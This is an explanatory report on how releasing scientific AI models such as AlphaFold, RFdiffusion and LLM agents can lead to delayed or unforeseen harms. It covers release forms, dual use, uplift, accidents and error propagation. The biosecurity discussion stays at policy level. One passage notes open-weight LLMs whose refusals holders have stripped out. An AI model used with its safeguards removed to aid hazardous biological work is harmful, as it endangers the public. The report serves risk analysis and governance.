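# Delayed and Hard-to-Foresee Harms from Releasing Scientific AI Models

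## What are scientific AI models, and what does it mean to release one?

Scientific AI models are artificial intelligence systems that researchers build or use for scientific prediction, design or discovery. The best known is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and for which two of its creators at Google DeepMind received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Developers often release such models for anyone to use. Researchers can start benefiting within days, but any harms may take years to appear or take a form that nobody had considered. The developer's ability to respond at that point depends largely on the form in which it released the model.

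Physics, chemistry and weather forecasting also have models of this sort, but most of the public debate concerns biological AI tools. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) defines these as tools that use biological data to produce biological predictions, insights or designs. Carter and Butchello wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers.

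### What goes in and what comes out

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, folded into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. A protein structure predictor takes the order of the amino acids, written as a string of letters, and produces a three-dimensional structure with an estimate of its confidence. Developers trained AlphaFold, one such predictor, on about 200,000 proteins whose structures laboratories had already worked out, according to *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), an assessment by the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States. In *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (*Scientific American*, August 2026), Randolph explained that a prediction takes minutes or hours and gives researchers a starting point that might otherwise have taken months or years to reach. Google DeepMind and EMBL-EBI's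 *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now offers more than 260 million of these predictions. However, many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict the switching.

A protein design model works in roughly the opposite direction. The user states what the protein should do, such as attach to a particular molecule on a cancer cell, and the model proposes a protein that may have no counterpart in nature. *Mapping the Landscape of AI-Enabled Biological Design* (Hie, 2025) describes how a widely used model, RFdiffusion, does this. In training, the developers add random noise to the coordinates of known proteins step by step, and the model learns to remove it. It can then start from pure noise and produce a new structure. If the user holds a target protein fixed, the model generates a partner that fits it. Researchers often use a second, predictive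 model to score the candidates, then test only the most promising in the laboratory. Structure predictors are therefore used in design too, and the two kinds of model are not sharply distinct. Biohub (2026), a research organisation in California, used its open structure predictor ESMFold2 to design proteins.

Genome models take in DNA, written as a sequence of four letters. Some, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, predict what a stretch of DNA does in a cell, including how active its genes are. A researcher can estimate the effect of a mutation by changing one letter and comparing the model's predictions before and after. Other genome models, such as Evo, predict the next letter from the letters before it, so they can write new DNA much as a chatbot writes sentences. Because DNA encodes both RNA and proteins, one such model can produce candidate DNA, RNA and protein sequences.

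Unlike all of these, a large language model (LLM) is general-purpose. Its training data are mainly text, it takes instructions in ordinary language, and it can operate other software. Given a goal, it can choose a structure predictor, write the code to run it, read the result and try again, work that used to require a trained person. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, on an OpenAI model from June 2026, found that the model excelled at carrying out protein design workflows and at reproducing published biological AI tools. The second ability matters for release decisions because a developer who publishes a method but withholds the finished model is relying partly on the model being hard to rebuild.

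The distinction between an LLM and the tools it operates is also becoming less clear. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design protein structures and sequences themselves, by reasoning and writing code. In the first laboratory round, however, specialised models still supplied the amino acid sequences and picked which candidates to test.

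### Why a prediction does nothing by itself

Each of these models outputs a computer file. Somebody has to make the molecule it describes and test whether it behaves as predicted before it can cure or harm anyone. Biologists describe their work as a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning, and a National Academies committee concluded that AI contributes most to the design stage and the thinking that precedes it. The tools do not necessarily make it easier to turn a file into a physical object (to cross the "digital–physical divide"), although the committee expected that automated laboratories might.

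Laboratory success rates indicate how much work remains after a protein is designed. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) that 35 of 322 proteins from OpenAI's first round, or 10.9%, bound to their targets, against 19% in the original RFdiffusion paper. Biohub reported 36–88% for small binding proteins and 15–29% for designs based on antibodies. The teams used different targets and tests, so the figures can't be used to rank the models. They do show that a large share of designs fail even to bind to a chosen molecule, which is only an early step towards a medicine.

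People disagree about how reassuring this is. At a workshop in January 2025, several protein designers argued that a design can become a hazard only once someone builds it. In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools*, a paper for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, Rivera (2025) agreed that a design must be built to do harm but doubted that building would stay so laborious. Rivera argued that as designs become more reliable, fewer need testing before one works, and that it is better to catch a threat at the design stage than after it is built. Biohub's best rates, published eight months after that paper, fit Rivera's expectation, at least for well-studied medical targets. The physical step still puts time between a release and any harm, and it gives makers of synthetic DNA a chance to check what customers order and who they are, which is known as synthesis screening.

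### Five forms of release

The main thing a developer releases or withholds is the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. Release is a matter of degree, and *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) set out an early scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science for policymakers, uses seven levels, from models that outsiders cannot access to models with everything public. Five forms cover most scientific cases, listed here from most to least reversible.

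| Form of release | What the developer can see | What it can change | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | All use by its own staff | Anything | All use |
| Web server | Each request and each result | The model and its limits, for every user at once | Any user, or the whole service |
| Programming interface (API) | Each request and result, but not what users' own software then does | The same, plus any retraining it lets users do | Any account, or the whole service |
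| Weights on application | Who asked for a copy and who downloaded one | The terms, and later versions | New downloads; existing copies only by legal demand |
| Open weights | Download counts at most | Later versions, which nobody has to adopt | Its own download page |

The three middle forms together make up managed access, in which the developer decides who may use the model and for what.

When a company uses a model only internally, outsiders see only what the company chooses to publish. The drug-design engine that Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, described in February 2026 is probably an example. The company reported accuracy well above AlphaFold's on one difficult benchmark. Even with internal use, the company's ability to withdraw the model depends on security, because anyone who stole a copy of the weights would have everything an open release provides. The *International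 AI Safety Report 2026* reported that no confirmed public case of such a theft was known as of December 2025.

With a web server, people submit a request on a web page and the developer's computers run the model. AlphaFold Server predicts structures for non-commercial users in this way. The developer also decides what users can request. Google DeepMind notes that the server handles a narrower range of small molecules and chemical modifications than the downloadable model does.

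An API does the same job for programs instead of people, so a laboratory's software can send requests automatically. According to Carter and Butchello, the host can monitor the number and pattern of queries, ask heavy users for more proof of identity, screen inputs for anything of concern, log what it flags and refuse to answer. They consider much of this monitoring underdeveloped. They also point out that an API can reach more people than a download, because a download is of little use to someone without the computers and skill to run it. Under Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome API Additional Terms of Service*, credentials are personal, and Google may ask users to verify who they are and can end their access. A user whom Google cuts off for a breach must also delete past results, but Google relies on the user to comply, because closing an account does not retrieve those results.

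A developer loses the most control over a model when someone first downloads its weights. Researchers who want the weights of Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* must apply through a form, and Google decides at its sole discretion whether to grant access. Each file contains an identifier tied to the application, and recipients may not share it outside their organisation. Google can therefore know who holds a copy and has some means of tracing a leaked one, but it cannot see what a laboratory predicts on its own machines. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* are looser in one respect, since they let holders pass copies to non-commercial recipients under the same terms. Google reserves the right to revoke permission, demand deletion and restrict use "to the extent feasible", a limit that applies to this whole form of release.

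With open weights, the developer no longer has even a list of who has the model. Hosting sites can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a real barrier to casual misuse, but anyone determined can find or keep a copy. The developer also cannot fix copies that others already have. Rivera concludes that no effective means of monitoring or control remains after an open release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the risks cross borders, which makes them a shared concern of governments that had no say in the release.

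Withholding the weights protects less than the table might suggest if the developer publishes the code and training data. As Carter and Butchello explain, a competent user with enough computing power can then train an equivalent model. For the largest LLMs, that computing power costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Some biological AI tools need far less. By Rivera's figures, training AlphaFold 3 took about 650 times as much computation as training RFdiffusion. The reversibility of a release therefore depends partly on how easily other people could rebuild the model, and a small design tool may be quite easy to rebuild.

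### Dual use, marginal risk and uplift

Knowledge or a tool is dual-use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Carter and Butchello give the example of a model that helps vaccine developers understand how an emerging virus behaves, knowledge that could also help someone trying to make a virus worse. Dual use is difficult for developers to handle because both uses draw on the same ability. Rivera observes that limiting a technology's hazardous capabilities often reduces its harmless ones too.

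Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people could already do with other available tools. If three equally capable models are already on the internet, a fourth adds little risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats marginal risk as a useful test but warns that small additions accumulate. Suppose ten releases each raise some risk by 5% over its previous level. Each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, but together the releases would raise the risk by 63%.

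Uplift is the measured improvement in what a person can do when they have a model. If 40 of 100 students complete a planning exercise with textbooks and a search engine, and 55 of another 100 complete it when they also have the model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The National Academies use the word more loosely, for any capability that AI tools add. The model in this example has a clear uplift over textbooks, but releasing it adds very little marginal risk if the students could have downloaded an equally good one last year. Much of the disagreement about particular models is about which baseline to use.

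### Late harms and unforeseen harms

Delayed harm appears long after the release that contributed to it. Hard-to-foresee harm is harm that a reasonable assessment at the time of release would probably have missed. Either can occur without the other. A smoker who falls ill after thirty years suffers a delayed harm that was foreseen, since every packet carried a warning. A dinner guest who reacts badly to a dish because of an allergy nobody at the table knew about suffers a harm that is immediate but was hard to foresee. A harm can also be both delayed and hard to foresee. The coolants used in refrigerators in the 1930s seemed safe, and scientists discovered only in the 1970s that such chemicals could damage the ozone layer.

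Whether a harm counts as hard to foresee depends on what a reasonable assessment would have found, so a developer cannot call a harm unforeseeable just because they missed it or never looked for it.

Developers also have to handle the two kinds of harm differently. If a developer foresees a delayed harm, it can plan for it at release by choosing a more restricted form of release or leaving something out of the model. If it doesn't foresee the harm, it can respond only with whatever control it kept over the model. When a problem is discovered in the fifth year, a developer that hosts the model on a web server can restrict the service for every user the same day, while one that published open weights can issue a warning and a new version. Google's terms for the AlphaGenome weights cap its own liability at $500, but they give either side at least two years to bring a claim from the day it learned,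 or should have learned, of the facts, because breaches in scientific research can take time to surface.

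## Why might harm appear years after a release?

To cause harm with a scientific AI model, a person also needs the skill to run it, the materials and equipment to make what it designs, and, unless the harm is accidental, the intention to do harm. Even an accident requires someone to act on the model's output. A release makes the model available on a known date, and open weights stay available indefinitely. The other conditions may not be met until years later, long after the developer has finished assessing the model. In other cases the harm starts early, but people take years to notice it or find its cause.

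### When something that was missing becomes cheap

Before Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 in July 2021, it consulted more than 30 specialists in fields such as biology, biosecurity and bioethics. In *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release*, Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues (2022) concluded from these talks that AlphaFold would be of little extra help to anyone who wanted to do harm with proteins, because of the many practical barriers. Those barriers depend on laboratories, skills and prices, which can change, so the conclusion could become outdated even if the model stays the same.

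*Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), lists laboratory automation and the falling cost of making and reading DNA among the changes that are giving other people access to capabilities only states once had. An assessor who dismissed a risk in 2021 because the necessary DNA cost too much was assuming that the price would stay high.

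This mechanism leads to harm only if everything that was missing becomes available. Cheap DNA is of little use to somebody who can't work out why an experiment failed. Access to a material can also stay restricted after its price falls, which is the purpose of synthesis screening. Cheaper sequencing also helps defenders. In *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, Griffin, Howard and colleagues mention hopes of detecting new outbreaks early by sequencing genetic material from wastewater. The old model may also be obsolete by the time the last barrier falls, in which case it adds little risk.

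### Models that lead to other models

A harmless model can make a riskier one possible. Griffin and colleagues acknowledged a mild version of this in their May 2024 explanation of why Google DeepMind considered AlphaFold 3 safe to release. They wrote that AlphaFold was not a protein design tool but had a "shared intellectual lineage" with models that were, because its success had supported progress in that field.

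The protein design model RFdiffusion is an example of such a lineage. Watson, Juergens and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *De novo design of protein structure and function with RFdiffusion*. They built it by retraining an existing structure predictor, RoseTTAFold, for design. When they trained the same network for equally long without RoseTTAFold's earlier training, the results were far worse. RFdiffusion's ability to design new proteins evidently depended in large part on what RoseTTAFold had learned from predicting natural ones. Watson and colleagues added that they could in principle have used AlphaFold 2 instead of RoseTTAFold.

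AlphaFold 2 also contributed to RFdiffusion, though it was not the parent model. Its practice of feeding a prediction back into the model for another pass inspired one of RFdiffusion's training techniques. Watson and colleagues also used AlphaFold 2 to check designs, counting one as a computational success only if AlphaFold 2 confidently predicted the intended shape. According to *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning*, screening candidates with AlphaFold 2 or RoseTTAFold raised the success rate of an older design method nearly tenfold. RFdiffusion therefore depended on the published ideas and everyday use of earlier models as well as on weights, so a developer that withholds its weights but publishes its method limits only some of the ways its model can contribute to later ones.

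An assessor in 2021 could have seen the general direction of this work, because it was already public. Anishchenko, Chidyausiku and colleagues (2020) posted the preprint *De novo protein design by deep network hallucination* on 23 July 2020, a year before AlphaFold 2's release. They gave trRosetta, an earlier structure predictor, random strings of amino acids, changed one amino acid at a time, and favoured the changes that made the predicted structure sharper. In the version published in *Nature* in December 2021, Anishchenko, Pellock and colleagues (2021) reported making 129 of the resulting proteins in the laboratory. In the first tests, 27 of these folded in a way that matched the predictions, and the three whose structures the team worked out in detail were close to the designs. They concluded that networks trained to predict structures "can be inverted to design new proteins".

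Better protein design was a delayed consequence of AlphaFold 2. A careful assessor in 2021 could have foreseen that better structure predictors would probably lead to better design tools, but not how much better or how soon. Google DeepMind's reviewers did ask how AlphaFold might interact with future advances, and concluded that those advances "would need to be evaluated carefully". That is sensible, but it leaves the evaluation to whoever builds the next model, and by then nobody can take back an open release that the next model draws on.

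Even so, counting the descendants probably should not have changed the decision. A model's descendants are a reason to restrict it only if they could not easily have come from another source, and RFdiffusion came from RoseTTAFold, which another group built. Restricting a model also does not reliably prevent others from building on its design. *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design* describes Boltz-1 as an open-source derivative of AlphaFold 3, whose weights Google gives out only on application, and lists a protein design program that already runs on Boltz-1. The descendants would also have to be dangerous to justify restriction, and the published work with these design models is overwhelmingly medical or basic science.

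### Better use of the same model

A model can become more useful after release without retraining. Pacesa, Nickel and Schellhaas (2025), in *One-shot Design of Functional Protein Binders with Bindcraft*, turned AlphaFold 2's weights into a design tool. Their program keeps altering a proposed protein until AlphaFold predicts that it will attach to the chosen target. Between 10% and 100% of the designs worked in the laboratory, depending on the target, and one application reduced antibody binding to birch allergen in patient samples. The first version of the paper, *BindCraft* (2024), appeared a little over three years after AlphaFold 2's release. According to *Fast and Ultra-Capable Protein Design*, methods of this type have so far done better at designing binding proteins than models built for the purpose, though they use more computing power.

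The form of release mattered here. Anishchenko and colleagues needed around 20,000 steps for a single design, each with a new prediction. Someone who has the weights can run that many predictions unobserved, but the operator of a web server would notice that many requests and could cap them.

LLM agents, language models that plan a task and operate other software to complete it, could have a much broader effect. In 2024, Griffin and colleagues observed that people "must have scientific expertise" to use specialised biology models effectively. At the time, this counted in favour of release because it meant that few people could misuse the models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop the most advanced AI models, describes this expertise in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). A user has to choose a suitable tool, prepare its inputs, run it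 from a command line, write scripts, interpret technical output and connect several tools into one process. An agent can help with each of these tasks, so even without advancing biology, it could make existing tools usable by people who could not use them before.

The brief reports expert concerns and contains no measurements of its own. It draws partly on *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, in which Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a policy research organisation, tested agents based on seven LLMs. Many of the models scored at or near 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but all of them did worse when the question was set in a realistic research scenario. The agents could operate the two tools that RAND tried, but most could not do so consistently. Many failures came from mishandled data or from errors in working unsupervised, and more biological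 detail in the instructions did not reliably help. Lee and colleagues describe these as initial interactions and recommend testing whether agents can carry out design work.

Such results become outdated quickly. RAND published its findings on 25 June 2026, and one day later OpenAI gave selected organisations access to GPT-5.6 Sol, which SecureBio found to excel at running protein design workflows. Legitimate researchers are already benefiting from LLMs that can run scientific tools. In *The Virtual Lab*, an LLM acting as lead scientist directed a team of other LLM agents, with a human giving high-level feedback. The team combined three existing tools, including a version of AlphaFold, to design 92 nanobodies (small antibody-like proteins) against recent variants of the COVID-19 virus. Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built 'scientists' get the job done quickly* reports that the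 agents built the process in a few days and that two of the designs showed particular promise in the laboratory. OpenAI has since made such combinations routine. According to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*, the company's biology model can reach more than 50 scientific tools and data sources through a plug-in.

LLM agents have increased the number of people who can use specialised tools released before about 2024, and those who released the tools have no control over this. An agent adds no new users if it refuses to help, and in RAND's tests the leading closed models, or the filters around them, frequently declined requests that involved dual-use tasks. But the LLM's developer controls that protection, and it does not cover a capable open-weight LLM whose holder has removed the refusals. If LLMs learn to design proteins well without specialised tools, the old tools will stop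 adding much to anyone's abilities, harmful or otherwise.

### Cheaper computing

Running or rebuilding a model gets cheaper as chips improve and researchers find methods that need less computation. New methods can reduce computation abruptly. Watson and colleagues reported that RFdiffusion could generate a protein of 100 amino acids in as little as 11 seconds on one workstation graphics card, compared with about eight and a half minutes for an earlier method that searched with a structure predictor. At those speeds, a thousand designs take about three hours instead of six days.

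Falling costs matter most when a developer has published its method but withheld the finished model. Suppose that training an equivalent model costs $10 million today and the cost halves every year. After five years it would be about $310,000, which a well-funded laboratory could afford. Withholding the weights would have delayed access by some years, and the value of that delay depends on what people did in the meantime.

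Lower computing costs matter only if computing is the obstacle. Many biological AI tools already run on a single graphics card, so making them ten times cheaper to run lets in few new users. A longer list of candidate proteins also doesn't help someone who cannot make and test many of them, unless the computer's ranking is good enough that the first few work.

### Harm that nobody traces to its source

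The mechanisms above delay the harm itself, but harm can also occur early without anyone recognising the model's role in it. A manufactured molecule ordinarily carries no record of the software that produced its design, so investigators could identify a substance without learning whether an AI model was involved. They may be able to search logs if the model ran on the developer's servers, but with open weights there are no logs unless the user kept some.

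The harms of lead were recognized slowly. In the 1930s, Robert Kehoe was the leading authority on lead in the environment, and his findings determined a safe exposure limit that turned out to be wrong. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes this as a case of a few experts dominating a field, which leaves nobody well placed to find their mistakes. Something similar could happen with AI models, because a developer usually knows far more about its own model than anyone outside and has a stake in whether the model is judged safe.

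Harm tends to go unnoticed for a long time when it is spread thinly over many people or looks like something ordinary. Sudden, conspicuous harm is noticed sooner. Doctors would spot an unusual cluster of severe illness within weeks, even if establishing its origin took much longer.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known account of this problem is *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". Companies have invested in the technology, users have arranged their work around it, and both resist interference. Collingridge called this entrenchment. Scientific AI models can become entrenched quickly. By September 2022,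 about fourteen months after the release of AlphaFold's database and code, hundreds of thousands of people from more than 190 countries had used them, according to Kavukcuoglu and colleagues.

Genus and Stirling complain that few of the many people who cite Collingridge's dilemma read what he proposed to do about it. He advised decision-makers to keep several technical options open, proceed in small steps, and prefer choices whose mistakes would be discovered soon and cost little to correct. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. He called the expense of applying a remedy the "control cost". In his case studies, which included nuclear power, high-rise housing and the space shuttle, control costs were high for large projects with long lead times, heavy investment and special infrastructure.

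Nobody can recall open weights after release, because they are so cheap to copy. Yet Collingridge's indicators of scale would suggest that they are easy to correct, given their low copying cost and lack of special infrastructure. His underlying test, how long a mistake takes to discover and what it costs to remedy, fits them better. Control over existing copies goes from easy to nearly impossible on the day of release, with no period of gradual entrenchment.

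Some critics of the dilemma read Collingridge as treating technology and society as separate, when in practice people shape a technology throughout its development and can learn about its effects as they go. He replied in 1985 that the story of technology obviously includes its social and institutional side. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions three assumptions behind the dilemma, about the order of events, what counts as knowledge and who holds power. Genus and Stirling are more sympathetic, but note that Collingridge never explained how to decide who is affected by a technology or how those people could get a say.

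*Social Control of Technological Risks*, in the *UCLA Law Review*, accepts that there is a tension between knowledge and control but argues that control is not hopeless, because new technologies often do harm through familiar mechanisms. For example, people can predict the effects of a new engine's exhaust without understanding the engine. Strong control can also make up for poor knowledge. In civil aviation and nuclear power, engineers build in several layers of protection against failures they cannot fully predict. According to the article, the hard cases are those where the mechanism of harm is newly discovered, the risk depends mainly on how people respond to the technology, or the technology is too loosely defined for a rule to cover it. The article gives artificial intelligence and synthetic biology as examples of the last problem.

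Much of the danger from biological AI tools works through mechanisms biologists already understand, such as how toxins and infections injure people, so assessors have some basis for judging it. Whether harm occurs is harder to predict because it depends on what users choose to do. With open weights, safeguards have to be outside the model, which makes controls on physical materials more important than they would be for a technology its maker could still adjust.

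### Time lags in other technologies

Nuclear fission is a precedent for harm that appears years after publication. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published the chemical evidence for it in January 1939, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan six and a half years later, in August 1945. The main missing requirement was enough enriched uranium or plutonium, which took a national-scale industrial programme to produce. These materials are still very hard to get, which is why most of the world has been able to read about fission for more than eighty years without being able to build a weapon.

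The lags were longer for chemicals, about four decades for the refrigerator coolants that damage the ozone layer. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a group of fat-soluble organic chemicals that came under suspicion twice. In the early 1960s, Rachel Carson drew attention to the damage they did as they built up in animals. In the 1990s, Theo Colborn and colleagues found that some of the same chemicals interfered with hormones at much lower concentrations. Thirty years of scrutiny had not revealed this second mechanism, even though the chemicals were already known to be harmful.

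These cases show that long delays happen, and that neither wide use nor expert attention reliably shortens them. But they give no basis for estimating how long a delay to expect from an AI model, or how likely a late harm is. People remember them because something went wrong, and no comparable list exists of technologies that spread for forty years and did no late damage. The dates for the chemicals also mark when scientists understood a harm, which may be well after it began. Chemicals do their damage through normal use, while deliberate misuse of a biological AI tool requires someone who wants to cause harm and succeeds. Fission is a closer comparison because its use as a weapon was also deliberate, but a wartime government backed its development.

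Some feared harms never happen. In the early 1970s, biologists who had learned to combine DNA from different organisms worried that an altered organism might escape and spread catastrophically. They paused the work, assessed the risk, and resumed under stricter laboratory rules, and the catastrophe did not occur. *Social Control of Technological Risks* hesitantly counts this as a success, because the scientists knew so little at the time that they may simply have been lucky.

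## What harms could follow without anyone intending them?

A scientific AI model can contribute to harm even when everyone who uses it means well. Biologists had a similar concern in the 1970s, when they paused their work on recombinant DNA because they feared an accident rather than an attack. More people may attempt hazardous experiments, and some will make mistakes. Research may become less reliable or less varied. The benefits may go mostly to people who were already advantaged, and a discovery may weaken a protection that others rely on.

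The evidence for these harms is uneven. Laboratory accidents are well documented, but AI's contribution to them is still a forecast. Researchers have directly measured AI's effect on the breadth of science, with conflicting results. There is less evidence on copied errors and on who gains. In 2026, a discovery weakened an existing protection, the encryption used on the internet, although the US government and the companies involved say the discovery poses no immediate threat.

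### More experiments, more accidents

The fullest case for taking accidents seriously is GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, which Sudarshan and Hersman wrote in August 2026 for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. They argue that work on biological risks from AI has concentrated on biosecurity, which is about preventing deliberate misuse, and has neglected biosafety, which is about managing accidents and errors. They make three observations:

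- Laboratory accidents are a persistent source of biological harm, in legitimate research and in illicit weapons programmes alike.
- AI is making advanced biological work easier and increasing the number of people who attempt it, which may raise the total risk of accidents.
- AI may spread this work to more "gray zone" actors, such as under-resourced laboratories, hobbyists and newcomers with no biosafety capacity. They handle dangerous materials outside the standard protocols or at their margins, with intentions that are benign or ambiguous.

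Total accidents can rise even if no experiment becomes more dangerous. Suppose 1,000 laboratories handle hazardous material and each has a 1% chance of a serious accident in a given year. On average there will be 10 accidents a year. If another 1,000 laboratories start similar work with the same level of care, there will be 20. If the newcomers are less well trained and have a 3% chance each, there will instead be 40. To get back to 10 with 2,000 laboratories, the average risk would have to fall to 0.5%.

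AI could also reduce the number of experiments, because a good prediction can replace an experiment and a more reliable design needs fewer tests. But predictions have barely replaced experiments in structural biology, where that seemed most likely. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that researchers have kept determining protein structures by experiment at almost the same rate since AlphaFold 2 became available. Researchers seem to use the predictions to help with experiments. Most of those experiments are not hazardous, so this is only weak evidence about accidents, but it suggests that models won't automatically replace laboratory work.

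How much danger the extra work adds depends on what it involves. A thousand more groups designing proteins to treat allergies would add very little, while ten more groups working on dangerous viruses might add a lot. Some researchers are already seeking AI's help with dangerous viruses. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a threat assessment in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported disrupting five potential cases between December and August of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons. In two of them, researchers wanted help with experiments that enhance dangerous viruses in order to study them. Anthropic noted that intent is difficult to determine. Intent matters less for accident risk, because a well-meant experiment on an enhanced virus can still go wrong.

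Anthropic could find these cases because it runs Claude on its own servers. If a gray zone laboratory uses open weights, the developer has no record of that use, and nobody asks about the laboratory's training before it downloads the weights. GovAI recommends that developers require a biosafety certificate or similar assurance before granting managed access to models with sufficiently high-risk biological capabilities. It also wants insurers, funders and investors to consider biosafety standards, and it wants containment rules for automated laboratories that include conditions for halting an experiment. These last two measures would still have some effect with open weights because they apply to the laboratory, not the model.

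Sudarshan and Hersman describe accidents as frequent but usually less severe than some rarer forms of misuse. Accidents could therefore make up most of the incidents without causing most of the harm, unless one involved something that spreads from person to person. They also propose a central registry of AI-related biological incidents and near misses. Until someone builds one, it will be hard to tell whether AI is raising or lowering the number of accidents.

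### Errors that later work inherits

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett started much of the current debate about harm to science itself with *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They warned that AI tools could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. They argued that these tools appeal to scientists as a way to make up for human limits on time, attention and objectivity, and that this appeal also makes scientists trust them too readily. A scientist may mistake an accurate prediction for an explanation. A whole field may believe it is exploring every promising hypothesis when it is exploring only those its tools can test, or may treat a tool as neutral when it reflects its builders' choices. Messeri and Crockett feared "monocultures", in which a few methods and viewpoints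 crowd out the rest and mistakes become harder to notice.

This was an argument about a risk, and it offered no measurement of how often the risk is realised. The part about mistakes is still largely unmeasured. Even the predictions that AlphaFold marks as confident can be wrong. The blogger aritang, in notes on a talk by Stein, writes that about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold places with high confidence are still meaningfully out of position. That is an informal figure, so it should not carry much weight. If it is roughly right, though, and errors occur independently, a study that depends on the exact positions of five amino acids has a 41% chance of relying on at least one misplaced one. (Errors probably cluster, which would make the chance lower for most proteins and higher for a few.)

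Errors in predicted protein structures can spread because predictions now outnumber measurements. AlphaFold's public database holds about 1,300 predicted structures for every experimental structure AlphaFold was trained on. A biologist who looks up an obscure protein will usually find a prediction but no measurement to check it against. If the biologist builds on that prediction and others cite the result, a later reader may not realise that the original structure was never observed.

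Protein design has better protection against this, because somebody has to make the protein and test it. But design teams often screen their candidates with AlphaFold 2 first, and laboratory tests can only reveal errors in the designs that pass. If a good design is wrongly rejected, nobody makes the protein, so the mistake goes unnoticed. When many groups use the same filter, they could all miss the same class of useful proteins, which is close to what Messeri and Crockett mean by a monoculture.

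Hill and Stein found that laboratory structure work has continued at a steady rate, which is reassuring because it gives biologists a continuing supply of independent checks. But the mechanism is credible, and some errors must be getting through. No one knows how many published findings depend on them, and finding out would be laborious because someone would have to trace each finding back to a structure and then determine that structure by experiment.

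### Whether AI narrows research

A large study has tested the other half of the argument, that research will crowd into whatever the tools handle well. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI, and it identified 310,957, or 0.75% of the total. When checked against human experts' labels, the model scored 0.875, where 1 means no missed papers and no false alarms.

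To measure breadth, the researchers used a second model to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They took samples of papers that used AI and samples of papers that didn't, then measured the distance from each sample's average position to its farthest paper. They call this distance knowledge extent, and its median was 4.63% lower for the papers that used AI. The gap appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields.

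Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper cited one another 22% less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper, a pattern they describe as "lonely crowds" around popular topics. Papers that share a source but don't cite each other are usually further apart in subject than those that do. But the closest of these pairs are closer than any pair that does cite each other, which suggests that some groups are duplicating work without knowing it. How much AI a topic's researchers used depended on the availability of data, and hardly at all on the topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding.

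These results support a weaker claim than the one in the paper's abstract, which says that adopting AI "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied". The study compares AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. AI papers make up less than 1% of the total, so science overall could have stayed just as broad even if AI papers cover a narrower range of topics. Showing that science narrowed would require evidence that AI drew researchers away from other subjects. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. Their study also mainly covers the decades before generative AI, and they call their analysis of the newest tools preliminary, so the findings may not apply to protein design models or today's LLMs.

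AlphaFold 2 allows a better test of causation because its predictions arrived almost overnight. A US National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, describes this as one of the most clearly defined AI shocks in any scientific field. Hill and Stein compared proteins that had no known structure before July 2021 with proteins that already had one. Since AlphaFold gave new information mainly about the first group, it probably caused any change in the gap between them. Basic research on the first group rose by 15% to 40% relative to the second. Researchers had moved towards the less-studied proteins, the opposite of what the narrowing argument predicts. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, used the same release as a natural experiment and also present their findings as evidence against narrowing.

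Both sets of findings may be right. Most of the models that Hao and colleagues counted need plentiful data, so they draw researchers to subjects that already have it. AlphaFold supplied data where there had been none. *AI in Science*, another paper from the bureau, similarly predicts different returns from AI in data-rich biology than in parts of physics where informative anomalies are scarce. A model's effect on the breadth of research would then depend on whether it fills gaps in the data or relies on existing data. For AlphaFold, the better evidence points to broader research. Across science generally, AI use is modestly correlated with narrower work, but there is no proof that AI caused the narrowing.

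### Who gains

When a released model helps some laboratories more than others, those that gain least are harmed only if they compete with those that gain more. Laboratories often compete for grants, jobs and patents, so a small one can lose out when a large one gets more from a free structure predictor, even if the predictor improves the small laboratory's own work.

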